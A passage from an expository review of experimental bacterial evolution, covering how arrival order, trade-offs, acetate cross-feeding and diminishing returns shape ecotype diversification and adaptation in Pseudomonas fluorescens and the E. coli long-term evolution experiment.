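Brockhurst and colleagues added the residents and the invader at the same time, whereas Fukami, Beaumont and colleagues (2007) varied the timing in *Immigration history controls diversification in experimental adaptive radiation*. They introduced about a million smooth ancestral cells and about a million cells of one wrinkly type to unshaken flasks, in different orders and between six hours and four days apart. Including a control group that received only the ancestor, the experiment had seven treatments and 231 flasks.

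The ancestor diversified about as much as it did alone when it had a head start of a day or more. It hardly diversified when its head start was only six hours or when the wrinkly type came first.

The smooth cells could still produce specialists. When Fukami and colleagues moved some from flasks that had failed to diversify into fresh broth, the cells produced an average of 4.83 new types within six days, compared with 4.67 for the original strain. Specialists were present even in the flasks where none showed up on the plates. The researchers found them by using a modified strain in which any wrinkly mutation also switches on resistance to an antibiotic. All ten flasks tested this way contained several new wrinkly types, but only at frequencies between one in 10,000 and one in a million cells. Nine out of ten such mutants could spread when the researchers added them at similarly low frequency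 to a flask of smooth cells.

The mutants failed because another wrinkly type already occupied the surface, not because that type was better. Four wrinkly types that started at equal density ended up equally common, but any one of them dominated if it started with a thousand times as many cells as each of the others. Ecologists call such an advantage from arriving first a priority effect. A mutant starts as a single cell and needs about 20 doublings to reach the million cells the immigrant began with, which helps explain why a few hours mattered so much.

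The experiment shows that the wrinkly mutation greatly benefits a lineage when the surface is empty, but gives it almost no benefit when an equally good competitor already fills the surface.

Fukami and colleagues also followed the flasks for 40 days, mixing each one and moving a sample to fresh broth every five days from day 10. The order of arrival affected the number of types until day 25. The difference had disappeared by day 30 because the flasks that had diversified had lost types. The still flasks therefore seem unable to support as many types in the long run as evolve in the first week. The order of arrival determines whether there is a burst of diversification, but in this experiment it had no lasting effect on the number of types.

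### Niches that stay empty

A lineage may be unable to colonise an unoccupied niche that supplies too little energy. In *Ecological constraints on diversification in a model adaptive radiation*, Kassen, Llewellyn and Rainey (2004) let *P. fluorescens* diversify at different rates of disturbance and different levels of productivity, the energy that the environment supplies. Diversity peaked at intermediate levels of both and fell towards either extreme.

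Kassen and colleagues attribute the decline to the drawbacks of specialisation. A mutation that suits a cell to one niche often affects other traits, and some of these side effects are harmful. How much the harm matters depends on the environment. For example, the wrinkly spreader uses resources to make cellulose, which brings a net benefit only if there is enough food and its mat stays in place long enough. Selection may therefore favour different types in different places under conditions that prevent those types from coexisting.

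Models give other reasons why niches can stay empty. *Competition among small individuals hinders adaptive radiation despite ecological opportunity* models a lineage that can live on several resources but also depends on one that all types share. If the shared resource is scarce, the lineage specialises completely on one of the others and never splits, even though the rest are available. *Diversification under Global Competition* (2026) models types that all compete for shared resources, whatever their niche. This competition limits the total population and raises mortality in every niche. A newcomer dies out if its population starts below a minimum size, so the same niche can remain either empty or occupied, depending on its history.

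Both models imply that counting unused resources overestimates ecological opportunity, because a lineage must be able to live on a resource while still rare and not yet good at using it.

### General improvement against specialisation

An established ecotype can also disappear. In *Adaptation limits ecological diversification and promotes ecological tinkering*, Good, Martis and Hallatschek (2018) modelled a population that competes for several foods, any of which can support growth. Some mutations shift a cell's effort from one food to another and can start a new ecotype. Others raise the growth rate whatever the cell eats. These arise in every ecotype, and because the ecotypes overlap in what they eat, an improvement in one takes food from the others.

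Wong and Good (2026), in *Ecological diversification in rapidly evolving populations*, build on this model and give a formula for two foods and two types. When mutations are rare enough for the population to settle between them, the second type's share of the population is

f = f₀ + ΔX ÷ T, with T = (Δα)² ÷ (β(1 − β))

Here f₀ is its share when the two types have equal total uptake, and ΔX is its general advantage, the logarithm of the ratio of its total uptake to the other type's. Δα is the difference between the shares of effort that the two types put into the first food, and β is the share of growth that this food supports. T sets how large a general advantage can be before one type's share reaches zero and it dies out.

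With both foods in equal supply (β = 0.5) and types that mirror each other, so that f₀ is one half, the formula gives these values:

| Effort the two types put into the first food | T | Extra total uptake that lets one type eliminate the other |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 0.04 | about 2% |
| 40% and 60% | 0.16 | about 8% |
| 10% and 90% | 2.56 | about 260% |

When two ecotypes are similar, a single mutation that greatly improves one's general fitness can end their coexistence. Strongly specialized ecotypes can coexist despite a large difference in general fitness. A lineage that splits gradually must first pass through the stage when its two branches are still similar, while both keep acquiring general improvements at different times.

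In Good and colleagues' model, the population can reach what they call a diversification–selection balance. New ecotypes keep arising, but general improvements keep eliminating old ones, so there are fewer ecotypes than the foods could support. Adaptation therefore limits diversification even though every lineage can still mutate.

However, a full community can keep changing in this model. Good and colleagues found that even when there is no room for another ecotype, selection still favours shifting effort towards foods with less competition, which they call "ecological tinkering". This supports the view that adaptation can continue without a new niche.

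Wong and Good added clonal interference, which makes it harder for new ecotypes to persist. In a large population, the resident ecotype contains many lineages that differ in general fitness, and the fittest few will produce most of its future members. A mutation that opens a new niche usually arises in a cell somewhat less fit than those few. The new ecotype grows at first because its ecological advantage offsets its lower general fitness. As it becomes common, that advantage shrinks and no longer fully offsets the deficit. In simulations, new ecotypes that should have stabilised at half the population typically settled below that, and were more likely than the residents to die out later.

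Theorists have not settled whether clonal interference hinders diversification overall. *Molecular signatures of resource competition* (2021) concludes that it favours diversification, and earlier simulations also suggested that a larger supply of mutations produces more ecotypes.

For a population whose adaptation has slowed, a more important assumption is that beneficial mutations never become rarer, as reviewers of *Ecological diversification in rapidly evolving populations* point out. General fitness in the model therefore rises without end, so an ecotype is always at risk of being eliminated. Wong and Good themselves expect diminishing returns to stabilise an existing pair of ecotypes, because mutants from one ecotype would less often enter the other's niche and replace the lineage there. If so, established ecotypes are safer in the slowly adapting populations for which renewal matters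 than in populations still adapting quickly. The reviewers also note that the model leaves out cross-feeding, which Wong and Good plan to add in simple forms.

### The opposite result in E. coli

In *Adaptation increases the likelihood of diversification in an experimental bacterial lineage*, Spencer, Tyerman and colleagues (2008) reported the reverse of Buckling's finding. Their lineage was *E. coli*, which several related experiments have grown on a mixture of glucose and acetate.

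On this mixture, *E. coli* regularly splits into types that use the two foods differently. *The Repeatability of Adaptive Radiation During Long-Term Experimental Evolution of Escherichia coli* reports that colonies of different sizes evolved quickly in every population. In the three populations that researchers analysed in depth, both types ate glucose first but specialised differently. Herron and Doebeli (2013), in *Parallel Evolutionary Dynamics of Adaptive Diversification in Escherichia coli*, found that ecotypes in independent populations diverged with a similar genetic basis and dynamics.

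Adaptive dynamics is a theory that explains how adaptation can lead to such a split. Geritz, Kisdi and colleagues (2004) use it in *Adaptive Dynamics of Speciation* to ask under what ecological conditions selection promotes speciation. For a trait such as the effort spent on acetate, a population splits when selection has pushed the whole population to a value at which types slightly to either side do better than the type in the middle. Until the population reaches that value, mutants on one side do better and those on the other die out, so adaptation has to come before diversification.

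Populations do not always reach such a point. *Evolving life-history traits promote biodiversity via eco-evolutionary feedback mechanisms* notes that models with a single food meet the first condition by construction, but models with several foods may not. When the condition is not met, a lineage can settle on one food and stay there.

Adaptation to glucose can also make the second niche, growth on acetate, more valuable. Cells that grow faster on glucose use it up sooner, and *E. coli* releases acetate when it grows quickly on sugar. As the population adapts to glucose, there may be more acetate, and more time to grow on it, for a type that uses it well. This is a plausible explanation of the 2008 result, though the parallel divergence of ecotypes would also fit a population that merely had to evolve until splitting was advantageous.

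*New Insights into the Effects of Several Environmental Parameters* explains that the first *P. fluorescens* colonists prepare the second niche, at the surface, by using up oxygen. The unadapted ancestor does this within days. Further adaptation to the liquid adds little to the benefits of living at the surface, but it means a wrinkly mutant must outcompete fitter cells, and it may bring changes that work badly in a mat.

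*Trade-offs drive resource specialization and the gradual establishment of ecotypes* points out that without trade-offs, a single generalist could take over the whole population. Lasting ecotypes therefore need some trade-off between foods, but the same trade-off makes it harder for a specialist to switch to another food. Diversification should be easiest when being good at one food makes a cell somewhat worse at another, but not so much worse that its descendants cannot start using it.

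The *E. coli* ecotypes seem to fall within this range. In *Experimental demonstration of ecological character displacement*, researchers removed one of two ecotypes and let the other evolve alone. Its resource use shifted back towards that of its missing competitor. When the researchers restored the competition, the ecotypes diverged again. A specialised lineage could therefore still evolve towards a niche that became free, unlike the adapted *P. fluorescens* lines, which diversified little even when alone.

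Buckling's result and the *E. coli* result may also describe different stages of the same process. A lineage might have to adapt before splitting is advantageous, then lose the ability to split as it specializes. *P. fluorescens* in still broth would start near its peak ability to diversify and then decline, while *E. coli* on glucose and acetate would still be approaching its peak. Researchers could test this by taking frozen samples from many points in one lineage's history, letting each diversify in identical fresh flasks, and comparing the newly arisen specialists with their parents. If specialists from later samples are steadily less competitive while the unused food or space stays the same, the lineage's own adaptations are closing the niche. If they do better as the parent releases more by-products, adaptation is opening the niche.

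## How two ecotypes persist on one sugar in the LTEE

Shaking keeps the culture in each LTEE flask uniform, without the layers that gave *P. fluorescens* its niches in still broth, and glucose is the only sugar. *Adaptive Diversification in Genes That Regulate Resource Use in Escherichia coli* notes that it is less clear how bacteria could diversify under such conditions. By the competitive exclusion principle, types that compete for the same limiting resource cannot coexist permanently, so each flask should end up with only the type that grows best on glucose.

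In one of the twelve populations, Ara-2, two ecotypes have lived together since about generation 6,000. By then the rapid gains of the first 2,000 generations were over, so the population was already well adapted to its medium when it split.

### Large and small colonies

In *Long-term experimental evolution in Escherichia coli. VIII*, Rozen and Lenski (2000) named the two types L (large) and S (small) after the size of their colonies on agar plates. S had reached 11% of the population by generation 6,000.

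A type that makes up 11% of a population may be taking over or dying out, so Rozen and Lenski mixed L and S in different proportions. They found that each could invade the other when rare. Within 20 days, or about 130 generations, the mixtures converged on about 61% S.

L's maximum growth rate in fresh medium is about 20% higher than that of S. If only growth on glucose mattered, an equal mixture of the two would regrow 100-fold with L multiplying about 139-fold and S about 61-fold. The share of S would fall from 50% to about 30% in a day, and S would be close to extinction within two weeks. S persists, so it must make up the loss at some other time of day. Rozen and Lenski grew L in the medium until the glucose was gone, then tested S in what remained. S had the advantage there because it could live on substances that L had left behind.

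The proportions in Ara-2 itself did not stay near 61%. Over 14,000 generations, S ranged from about 10% to 85% of the population. Both types were still acquiring beneficial mutations, and each one could shift the proportions at which the two types grew equally fast.

The frozen samples alone could not rule out that S had repeatedly died out and evolved again from L. Rozen, Schneider and Lenski used mobile pieces of DNA as markers to reconstruct the family tree of the two types in *Long-term experimental evolution in Escherichia coli. XIII*. Later studies treat S and L as separately evolving lineages. According to *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community*, both still persist and have diverged in their genes, gene activity and metabolism. The same paper reports that 9 of the 12 populations split into two lasting lineages, with Ara-2 the best studied.

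*Beware batch culture* gives a stricter definition of a bacterial ecotype, from the microbiologist Frederick Cohan. Two populations are separate ecotypes if they belong to different branches of the family tree, occupy different niches, and can each undergo a selective sweep that leaves the other intact. The last condition matters most for long-term adaptation because a better glucose eater can then replace the other glucose eaters without eliminating the type that lives on their waste.

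### How fast growth leaves food for a slower type

The main waste product is acetate, which L can also grow on, so S's survival is puzzling. Huang, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution and stability of complex microbial communities driven by trade-offs*, point out that if L used acetate as well as S does, L would gain on S in every daily cycle until S disappeared. To persist, S needs an advantage on acetate that L cannot acquire without giving something up.

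*Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* (Mukherjee, Ealy and colleagues, 2023) traces this advantage to two limits on the cell's metabolism.

One limit concerns how cells get energy from glucose. They can respire it, breaking it down completely, or ferment it and release acetate. Fermentation wastes part of the food, but it needs less protein to produce energy at a given rate. A fermenting cell can put the protein it saves into ribosomes, the machines that build new proteins, and so grow faster. Above a threshold growth rate λ₀, a cell that grows at rate λ must release acetate at a rate of at least

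j = α(λ − λ₀)

where α is a constant. Below λ₀, a cell need not release any.

The other limit concerns the switch from glucose to acetate. A cell that grows on glucose breaks sugar down. A cell that grows on acetate has to run much of the same pathway in reverse, because it needs to make sugars and related compounds for itself. Some steps are effectively irreversible, so the reverse direction requires different enzymes, and running both directions at once wastes energy. Fast growth on glucose makes the reversal harder. The cell stops growing for a time, called the lag, which lasts at least

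T = β ÷ (λ_C − λ)

where β is another constant and λ_C is a critical growth rate. As a cell's growth rate on glucose approaches λ_C, its lag becomes infinitely long.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that λ_C is 1, λ₀ is 0.6, and two strains grow at 0.7 and 0.84, a modest difference of 20%. The faster strain releases 2.4 times as much acetate per cell (0.24 against 0.10, in units of α) and waits almost 1.9 times as long before it can use any (1/0.16 against 1/0.30, in units of β).

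In each daily cycle, L outgrows S while glucose lasts and releases acetate into the medium. When the glucose runs out, both types stop growing. S restarts sooner and eats much of the acetate before L resumes growth. S increases when L is common because there is a lot of acetate for each S cell. When S is common, each S cell gets little acetate, and L's faster growth on glucose matters more. This produces the negative frequency dependence that Rozen and Lenski had measured.

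Mukherjee and colleagues simulated the LTEE's daily cycle with these two rules. Two strains that both grew more slowly than λ₀ could not coexist, because neither released acetate. Many pairs of faster-growing strains could coexist. Selection in the LTEE favours faster growth, so a population with only one niche should tend to evolve towards growth rates at which a second niche exists. This supports the idea that adaptation can create the conditions for diversification, as it may have done in the *E. coli* populations on glucose and acetate.

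### Testing the acetate explanation

Mukherjee and colleagues then compared an L clone with an S clone from the LTEE. In medium with about 320 times the LTEE's glucose concentration, L grew faster on glucose and released acetate at a higher rate, as the first rule requires. To measure the lag, they used the LTEE's normal glucose concentration but added far more acetate than the bacteria would release themselves. L again took longer to switch. The evidence for the second rule is weaker because they measured the lag in only two wells per strain, with no independent repeats.

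The researchers also tried to end the coexistence by changing the medium. After mixtures of L and S had settled at a stable ratio, they moved samples into medium with extra acetate or with glycerol instead of glucose. L soon disappeared from both, while the two types continued to coexist in the normal medium.

The result with extra acetate is strong evidence for the explanation. S no longer depended on L for acetate, so L becoming rare no longer limited its growth. However, the dose was large, supplying twelve times as much carbon as the glucose. The glycerol result is harder to interpret. *E. coli* does not release acetate when grown on glycerol, which removes the niche of S, but L also grew more slowly than S on glycerol, so it would probably have lost regardless of the acetate.

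Other explanations fit less well. The LTEE medium contains too little sugar for fermentation products to build up to toxic levels, which in some cultures allows strains that do not ferment to survive beside strains that do. There is also no evidence that L and S specialise in different concentrations of glucose. S may survive starvation better, but Huang and colleagues argue that this alone could not keep two types together for long, because a single strain with the best compromise between growth and survival would eventually replace both. Acetate prevents this because L supplies it and S can use it better.

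Ascensao, Denk and colleagues (2023), in *Rediversification Following Ecotype Isolation Reveals Hidden Adaptive Potential*, followed mixtures of the two types through a day, measuring them about once an hour for the first eight hours. In clones from generation 6,500, S started growing almost immediately after the transfer to fresh medium, while L took two hours to start. L then grew faster and caught up. After the glucose ran out, both types kept growing if L was in the majority, but if S was, S grew only a little and L declined.

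These measurements agree with the acetate explanation, but they also show that S gets a head start at the beginning of the day, which the two rules do not cover. The niche of S therefore includes the first hours in fresh medium as well as the hours after the glucose is gone.

The niche also changed. In clones from generation 40,000, S gained most around when the glucose ran out, and L generally did better later in the day. Ascensao and colleagues suggest that S had evolved to take up acetate much sooner. That would be an improvement within S's niche, but two comparisons so far apart cannot show whether S improved faster after the split than before it.

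### Why no all-round type has taken over

A strain that grew as fast as L without releasing acetate would deprive S of its food, and one that grew as fast as L and switched to acetate as quickly as S would outcompete both ecotypes. Neither strain has appeared in Ara-2 in tens of thousands of generations, which Mukherjee and colleagues take as evidence that the two limits are very hard to overcome.

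They also simulated the repeated arrival of new strains. Adding a third strain always led to the loss of one of the three, and the program then introduced another with a random growth rate. They ran this simulation 10,000 times from random starting points, for 50,000 simulated days each. The runs converged on the same pair of strains, one with a growth rate close to the maximum, λ_C, and the other with a rate somewhat above the acetate threshold, λ₀. Near that pair, only strains almost identical to the residents could invade.

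Huang and colleagues conclude that a community of two specialists can be the stable end point of evolution, and that such communities may be very hard to disrupt. Their simulation supports a narrower claim because it keeps α, β, λ₀ and λ_C fixed and gives every strain the best combination of traits that the two rules allow. No mutation can therefore make a strain better in general, for example by helping it use every food more efficiently. In the model by Good, Martis and Hallatschek, such general improvements eliminated ecotypes. The simulation explains why the pair resists rivals subject to the same limits, but not why neither partner has gained a decisive general advantage over the other.

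### A coexistence that ended

In another LTEE population, Ara-1, one of two coexisting lineages did gain such an advantage. Maddamsetti, Lenski and Barrick reconstructed the population's history in *Adaptation, Clonal Interference, and Frequency-Dependent Interactions in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (2015) by tracking 42 mutations through frozen samples taken every 500 generations. Two branches, C1 and C2, began to spread at the same time soon after generation 5,000 and coexisted for more than 6,000 generations. C1 was in the clear majority by generation 8,000, but it later crashed, recovered, crashed again and was extinct by generation 15,000.

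Clonal interference can also keep two lineages together for a while if their beneficial mutations give similar advantages. But a mutation with an advantage of only 1% goes from 1% to 99% of a population in about 1,300 generations, and other mutations in Ara-1 spread quickly both before and after this episode. The delay and the sharp reversals suggested that something was protecting whichever branch became rare.

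To test this, Maddamsetti and colleagues let C1 and C2 clones compete at three starting ratios. Clones from generation 7,500 were equally fit at every ratio, although they differed by at least nine mutations. Clones from generation 10,000 gave a different result:

| Starting share of C2 | Fitness advantage of C2 over C1 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.4% |
| 50% | 2.9% |
| 90% | 0.9% |

C2 did better when it was rarer, as negative frequency dependence requires, but it outcompeted C1 at all three ratios. Maddamsetti and colleagues suggest that C1 might still have persisted at less than 5% of the population. But a straight line through C2's advantage at the three ratios reaches zero only at a C2 frequency above 100%, so these two clones may have had no stable mixture. In the flask, C1 still made up about half the population at that time. The mismatch probably arose because each branch contained many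 genotypes, and one clone from each could not represent them all.

The table also suggests that a small fitness gain could end a coexistence like this. C2's advantage changed by 4.5 percentage points between a share of 10% and a share of 90%, so a general improvement slightly larger than that could outweigh all the protection that rarity gave C1. Single beneficial mutations in the LTEE typically raise fitness by 1% to 10%, so one large mutation or a few small ones would be enough. The winning branch had accumulated at least 14 mutations by the time C1 disappeared, although some may have had no effect on fitness.

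Maddamsetti and colleagues illustrate the process with a hypothetical case in which C2 first settles at 20% of the population. A beneficial mutation in C1 lowers that stable share to 5%, and one in C2 then raises it to 50%. Another mutation makes C1 fitter than C2 at every ratio, and C2 dies out. In the real population, C1 died out. The same kind of mutations also moved S's share between 10% and 85% in Ara-2, but there the frequency dependence was strong enough to keep both types alive.

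Nobody knows how C1 and C2 coexisted in the same flask. One may have grown better when glucose was plentiful and the other when it was scarce, or one may have fed partly on the other's waste. Maddamsetti and colleagues call the episode a possible case of "failed speciation". Only the frozen samples reveal it, because the later population shows no trace of it. Counting surviving ecotypes can therefore miss splits that lasted thousands of generations.

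### Removing L

Coexistence can end when competition eliminates one type or when researchers grow the other type alone. Ascensao and colleagues took an S clone from generation 6,500, soon after the split, and started 12 cultures in the LTEE medium without L. After nine days, or about 60 generations, two cultures produced large colonies among the small ones. DNA sequencing ruled out contamination, and the large colonies bred true. The researchers called the new type S_B, for S-big.

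The same experiment with S clones from generations 17,000 and 40,000 produced no large colonies in 24 cultures per generation. If all 60 cultures had been equally likely to produce large colonies, the chance that the only two to do so would both come from the 12 cultures of the earliest generation would have been about 4%. The later clones therefore probably diversified less readily in this medium, but the difference is uncertain because only two cultures produced large colonies.

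They had not lost the ability altogether. S_B appeared within one to three days in nearly all cultures from all three time points when they were grown in a rich broth in which S_B is fitter than S. S could still produce a new type after more than 30,000 generations as a specialist. Buckling's *P. fluorescens* lines, by contrast, diversified little once they had adapted.

To test whether the S_B clones had a new niche as well as a new colony shape, Ascensao and colleagues returned them to the LTEE medium to compete with their parents. All the clones did better when rare than when common, and many could invade a population of S. Some showed no advantage even at the lowest share tested, so they may not be able to coexist with S. In competition with L, all the S_B clones except one from generation 17,000 also did better when rare, and at least some could invade.

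But S_B could not invade when it started as a small minority in a mixture of L and S close to their usual balance, although either ecotype alone leaves room for it. This explains why S_B has not taken hold in Ara-2, where S must often have had the chance to produce it. Brockhurst and colleagues similarly found that wrinkly residents stopped a *P. fluorescens* invader from evolving wrinkly types. In both experiments, a lineage that seemed unable to diversify faced a competitor in the niche it could have entered.

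### A replacement that differs from the original

Huang and colleagues describe S_B as L-like and cite it to support their account that a lost ecotype is soon replaced by another with the same traits. Measurements by Ascensao and colleagues only partly support this. Like L, S_B is slower than S to start growing in fresh medium. But S_B from generation 6,500 had no clear advantage over S during rapid growth on glucose, when L gains most. It gained after the glucose ran out, when L does worse than S. Among the clones from generation 40,000, S_B was more like L, growing better on glucose while S did better afterwards.

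S_B also differed from L in gene activity. In the clones from generation 6,500, S_B resembled its parent S much more than it resembled L, and most of its changes from S were in different pathways than those that changed in L. S_B and L did share lower activity of the genes for ribosomal proteins, which may help explain why both start slowly.

Removing L left resources and times of growth that S was not using fully, and descendants of S evolved to use them differently from L. The niches in a flask depend partly on which types already live there, so two lineages that enter after the same removal may have different opportunities for further adaptation. Ascensao and colleagues did not follow S_B long enough to find out how quickly it would keep improving.

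They could not find the genetic cause of S_B either, because the clones shared no mutation that distinguished them from S. Damage to DNA repair had raised the mutation rate in Ara-2 about a hundredfold before the split, so each clone carried several mutations, most of which probably had little effect. Many different mutations may produce S_B, as many produce the wrinkly spreader, or the cause may be a heritable change that does not alter the DNA sequence. Huang and colleagues offer a reason why such a change might come easily. Researchers have raised the growth rate of *E. coli* on several foods, sometimes dramatically, by changing only how strongly the cell switches on particular genes. If growth rate is that easy to adjust, a few changes in gene regulation could move a lineage from one way of life to another.

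When L grew alone, Ascensao and colleagues saw no diversification. The acetate explanation does not easily account for this, because L releases more acetate than S and so should leave more room for a newcomer. The change that L needs may be rarer or require other conditions. The original population, after all, took thousands of generations to produce S. L may instead have split into types whose colonies look the same. The researchers noticed S_B only because its colonies were larger, and they suggest DNA sequencing or barcodes to look for splits that colony size does not reveal.

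## Whether the split sped up adaptation in the LTEE

Most LTEE populations split into coexisting lineages, and every population whose fitness researchers could still measure kept improving through generation 60,000. The splits may have sustained this improvement, or the bacteria might have improved just as fast without them. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski made the strongest case for the second possibility in *Long-term dynamics of adaptation in asexual populations* (2013) by deriving the slowing fitness curve from a model with no new niche.

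### A fitness curve with only one niche

The curve is a power law:

w = (bt + 1)^a

w is the average fitness relative to the ancestor, and t is the number of generations. The parameter b determines how early the slowdown begins, and a determines how much fitness still rises afterwards. Lenski and colleagues report that a = 0.0950 and b = 0.00515 best fit the first 50,000 generations. At generation 50,000, bt + 1 is 258.5, so w is 258.5^0.0950, or about 1.695. The average population should therefore grow about 70% faster than the ancestor when the two share a flask.

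In Wiser and colleagues' model, the curve results from clonal interference and diminishing returns. A simplified derivation shows how. Under clonal interference, useful mutations are always present, so the pace depends mainly on how long the winning one takes to spread. A mutation with half the advantage takes about twice as long and adds half as much, so the logarithm of fitness rises at a rate proportional to s², the square of the advantage. Diminishing returns make s shrink as fitness rises. Suppose that s = s₀ ÷ w^g, where s₀ is the benefit in the ancestor and g is the strength of diminishing returns. Then

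d(ln w)/dt = v₀ ÷ w^(2g)

where v₀ is the speed at the start. The solution is

w = (2g·v₀·t + 1)^(1/(2g))

This is the power law, with a = 1/(2g) and b = 2g·v₀. The fitted value of a gives a g of about 5.3. A mutation that raises the ancestor's fitness by 10% would therefore add only about 1.2% in a strain with a fitness of 1.5.

When Wiser and colleagues fitted the power law to only the first 20,000 generations, it accurately predicted the rest of the fitness curve. A hyperbola that levels off at a fitness of about 1.70 consistently predicted too little improvement. For generations 40,000 to 60,000, the hyperbola predicted a fitness gain of 1.3% and the power law 3.9%, while Lenski and colleagues measured 5.1%. The power-law model also predicted that populations with damaged DNA repair would gain fitness faster, and they did.

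The measured 5.1% is somewhat more than the power law predicted, though the difference was only marginally significant. Another source of improvement could have made a small contribution, but this result isn't evidence for any particular one.

*Modelling and simulating Lenski's long-term evolution experiment* (Baake, González Casanova and colleagues, 2018) later made the model more rigorous. It kept diminishing returns but described more explicitly how the bacteria grow within each day.

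The good fit shows that the average curve can be explained without a new niche, but niches may still have contributed. Wiser and colleagues estimated a and b from populations that had mostly split, so the estimates already include any effect of the splits. If the populations split at different times, averaging would also largely hide a short burst of adaptation after each split.

Good and Desai (2014), in *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics*, found that a slowing fitness curve barely distinguishes between competing explanations. Fitness gains can slow even in a model where mutations do not affect each other, because the population gradually uses up a limited supply of beneficial mutations.

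The fitness curves of single populations are too imprecise to settle whether a split sped up adaptation. Good and Desai measured fitness as an advantage per generation and found a typical error of about 3 percentage points for one population at one time point. Their fitted curve rises by about 1.9 points between generations 10,000 and 15,000. If a split had doubled one population's rate of adaptation during that time, the extra gain would have been smaller than the error of a single measurement. Averaging several measurements would help, but only a large or lasting acceleration would be clear.

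### Why mutations keep spreading while fitness barely rises

DNA sequencing gives a more detailed record than the fitness curve. Good, McDonald and colleagues sequenced samples from every 500 generations for *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations* (2017). They identified lasting splits in at least nine populations and found that mutations continued to take over within each coexisting lineage.

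This kind of sequencing shows how common each mutation is, but not which mutations occur in the same cell. A split is still visible because it limits how common a mutation can become. If one lineage makes up 30% of the population, a mutation that takes over that lineage stops at 30%, and one that takes over the other lineage stops at 70%.

Researchers can also identify lineages by tracking mutation frequencies, which tend to rise and fall together within a lineage and move in opposite directions in competing lineages. Li and Barton (2024), in *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection*, used this pattern to find signs of LTEE lineages that earlier work had not described. These lineages may not be ecotypes, since clonal interference also produces competing lineages. Li and Barton caution that their estimates of a mutation's benefit assume direct competition,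 which may not hold for lineages in different niches.

To measure the pace of genetic change, researchers add up the frequencies of all mutations in a sample. A mutation in every cell counts as 1 and a mutation in half the cells counts as 0.5. According to *Dynamics of genetic variation in transcription factors*, this total rose quickly and almost steadily in the LTEE, even though fitness gains declined.

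Diminishing returns can produce much of this mismatch without any new niche. The following table uses the fitted power law and assumes that the first beneficial mutation raises fitness by 10%. Dividing the gain in log fitness by the benefit of each mutation gives the number of mutations needed.

| Generation | Fitness | Benefit of the next mutation | Beneficial mutations so far |
|---|---|---|---|
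| 0 | 1.00 | 10% | 0 |
| 2,000 | 1.26 | 3.0% | 4 to 5 |
| 10,000 | 1.46 | 1.4% | about 12 |
| 50,000 | 1.70 | 0.6% | about 29 |

The first 12 mutations raise fitness by 46%, and the next 17 raise it by only another 16%. More than half of the mutations therefore spread after most of the fitness gain has occurred.

By generation 40,000, the real bacteria had probably acquired more beneficial mutations than the roughly 25 in the simplified calculation. Good and Desai report about 60 mutations per genome by then in populations with normal mutation rates. They estimate that mutations with no effect on fitness accumulate at no more than 0.0007 per generation, or 28 in 40,000 generations, which leaves more than 30 that were probably beneficial.

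Combining the fitness and mutation data let Good and Desai rule out many existing explanations. The data fitted a two-stage history in which strong diminishing returns were followed by a steady supply of beneficial mutations with an unchanging distribution of effects. Interactions between mutations or competition between coexisting lineages could maintain such a supply.

Turnover alone therefore cannot show that a split sped up fitness gains. Researchers often cannot tell which of the spreading mutations are beneficial. Tenaillon, Barrick and colleagues (2016) name this as a central difficulty in *Tempo and mode of genome evolution in a 50,000-generation experiment*, even though they had 264 complete genomes from the twelve populations.

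A split can also raise the number of takeovers without any lineage adapting faster. Suppose a mutation takes over an undivided population every 1,000 generations, or ten times in 10,000 generations. If the population splits in two and each lineage continues at the same pace, there are 20 takeovers in the same time. The sum of frequencies avoids this problem. If the lineages make up 30% and 70% of the population, one takeover in each adds 0.3 + 0.7 = 1, the same as one takeover in the undivided population.

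Measuring fitness before and after particular mutations spread is more informative. Tanush Jagdish did this for his doctoral thesis, *The dynamics of fitness and pleiotropy in a long-term evolution experiment with Escherichia coli* (2023), with a population that had already adapted for more than 30,000 generations. According to the abstract published by the LTEE, fitness rose as beneficial mutations spread, although they spread much less often than before. This supports the view that adaptation continues in an old niche, but Jagdish did not test what happens after a split.

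### Disabling genes in the ancestor, L and S

If the niche of S renewed adaptation, S should have had larger improvements available than a lineage that stayed in the old niche. *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community* tests this most directly, by comparing the LTEE ancestor with an L clone and an S clone, both from generation 6,500 of Ara-2, fewer than 500 generations after the split.

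In each strain, the researchers inserted pieces of DNA, each with a unique barcode, at random places in the genome. An insertion usually disables the gene it lands in. A typical gene had about 20 different insertions, so the researchers could estimate the effect of losing almost any gene that the cell does not need to survive.

The researchers grew the mutants of each strain together and tracked their barcodes by sequencing over several days. For example, a mutant that doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000 cells over four days of the LTEE routine (about 26.6 generations) has an advantage of ln 2 ÷ 26.6, or about 2.6% per generation.

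The ancestor had by far the largest gains available, which is direct evidence that the whole range of beneficial effects, not just those of a few well-known mutations, shrank during the first 6,500 generations.

When S and L grew together in about their usual proportions, S had larger gains available than L. The researchers suggest that S had only begun to exploit growth on acetate, while L had inherited the glucose niche to which the population had been adapting for thousands of generations. The speed of adaptation is roughly proportional to the square of the available gain, so gains a third larger would make S adapt about 1.8 times as fast, all else being equal.

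S and L both had larger gains available on acetate alone than in any other condition, which the researchers take as a sign that both could still improve considerably on acetate. But the ancestor had larger gains available than either S or L in every condition in which they tested all three. At best, the split made S adapt faster than its well-adapted relatives, but still more slowly than the population adapted at the start of the experiment.

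S had already improved a great deal on acetate. To plan the tests, the researchers measured the unmodified strains' growth rates on it, which were about 0.08 per hour for the ancestor, 0.12 for L and 0.18 for S. S was therefore growing 50% faster than L within 500 generations of the split. If the last common ancestor of the two types grew on acetate about as fast as L, S gained that 50% after the split. By comparison, the fitted power law gives a rise in average fitness in the LTEE of only about 0.7% between generations 6,000 and 6,500.

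That gain does not measure fitness, however. The test medium contained 2,000 mg of sodium acetate per litre, while the LTEE medium contains only 25 mg of glucose per litre, from which the bacteria produce a little acetate. In the flask, S also benefits from switching to acetate quickly, which a test of steady growth does not measure. A large gain on entering a niche, like that of the first wrinkly spreaders at the surface, is also weak evidence of how fast the lineage improves afterwards.

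### What the gene test leaves open

The gene test compares S with L, but renewed adaptation means that S gained fitness faster than its own lineage had before the split. The researchers did not test a clone from just before the split, so L has to stand in for it. This seems reasonable if the parent resembled L, as earlier work suggested. But in most test conditions, disabling genes in S had effects more like those in the original ancestor than those in L, which surprised the researchers. L may also have changed considerably after the split, which would make it a poor substitute for the parent.

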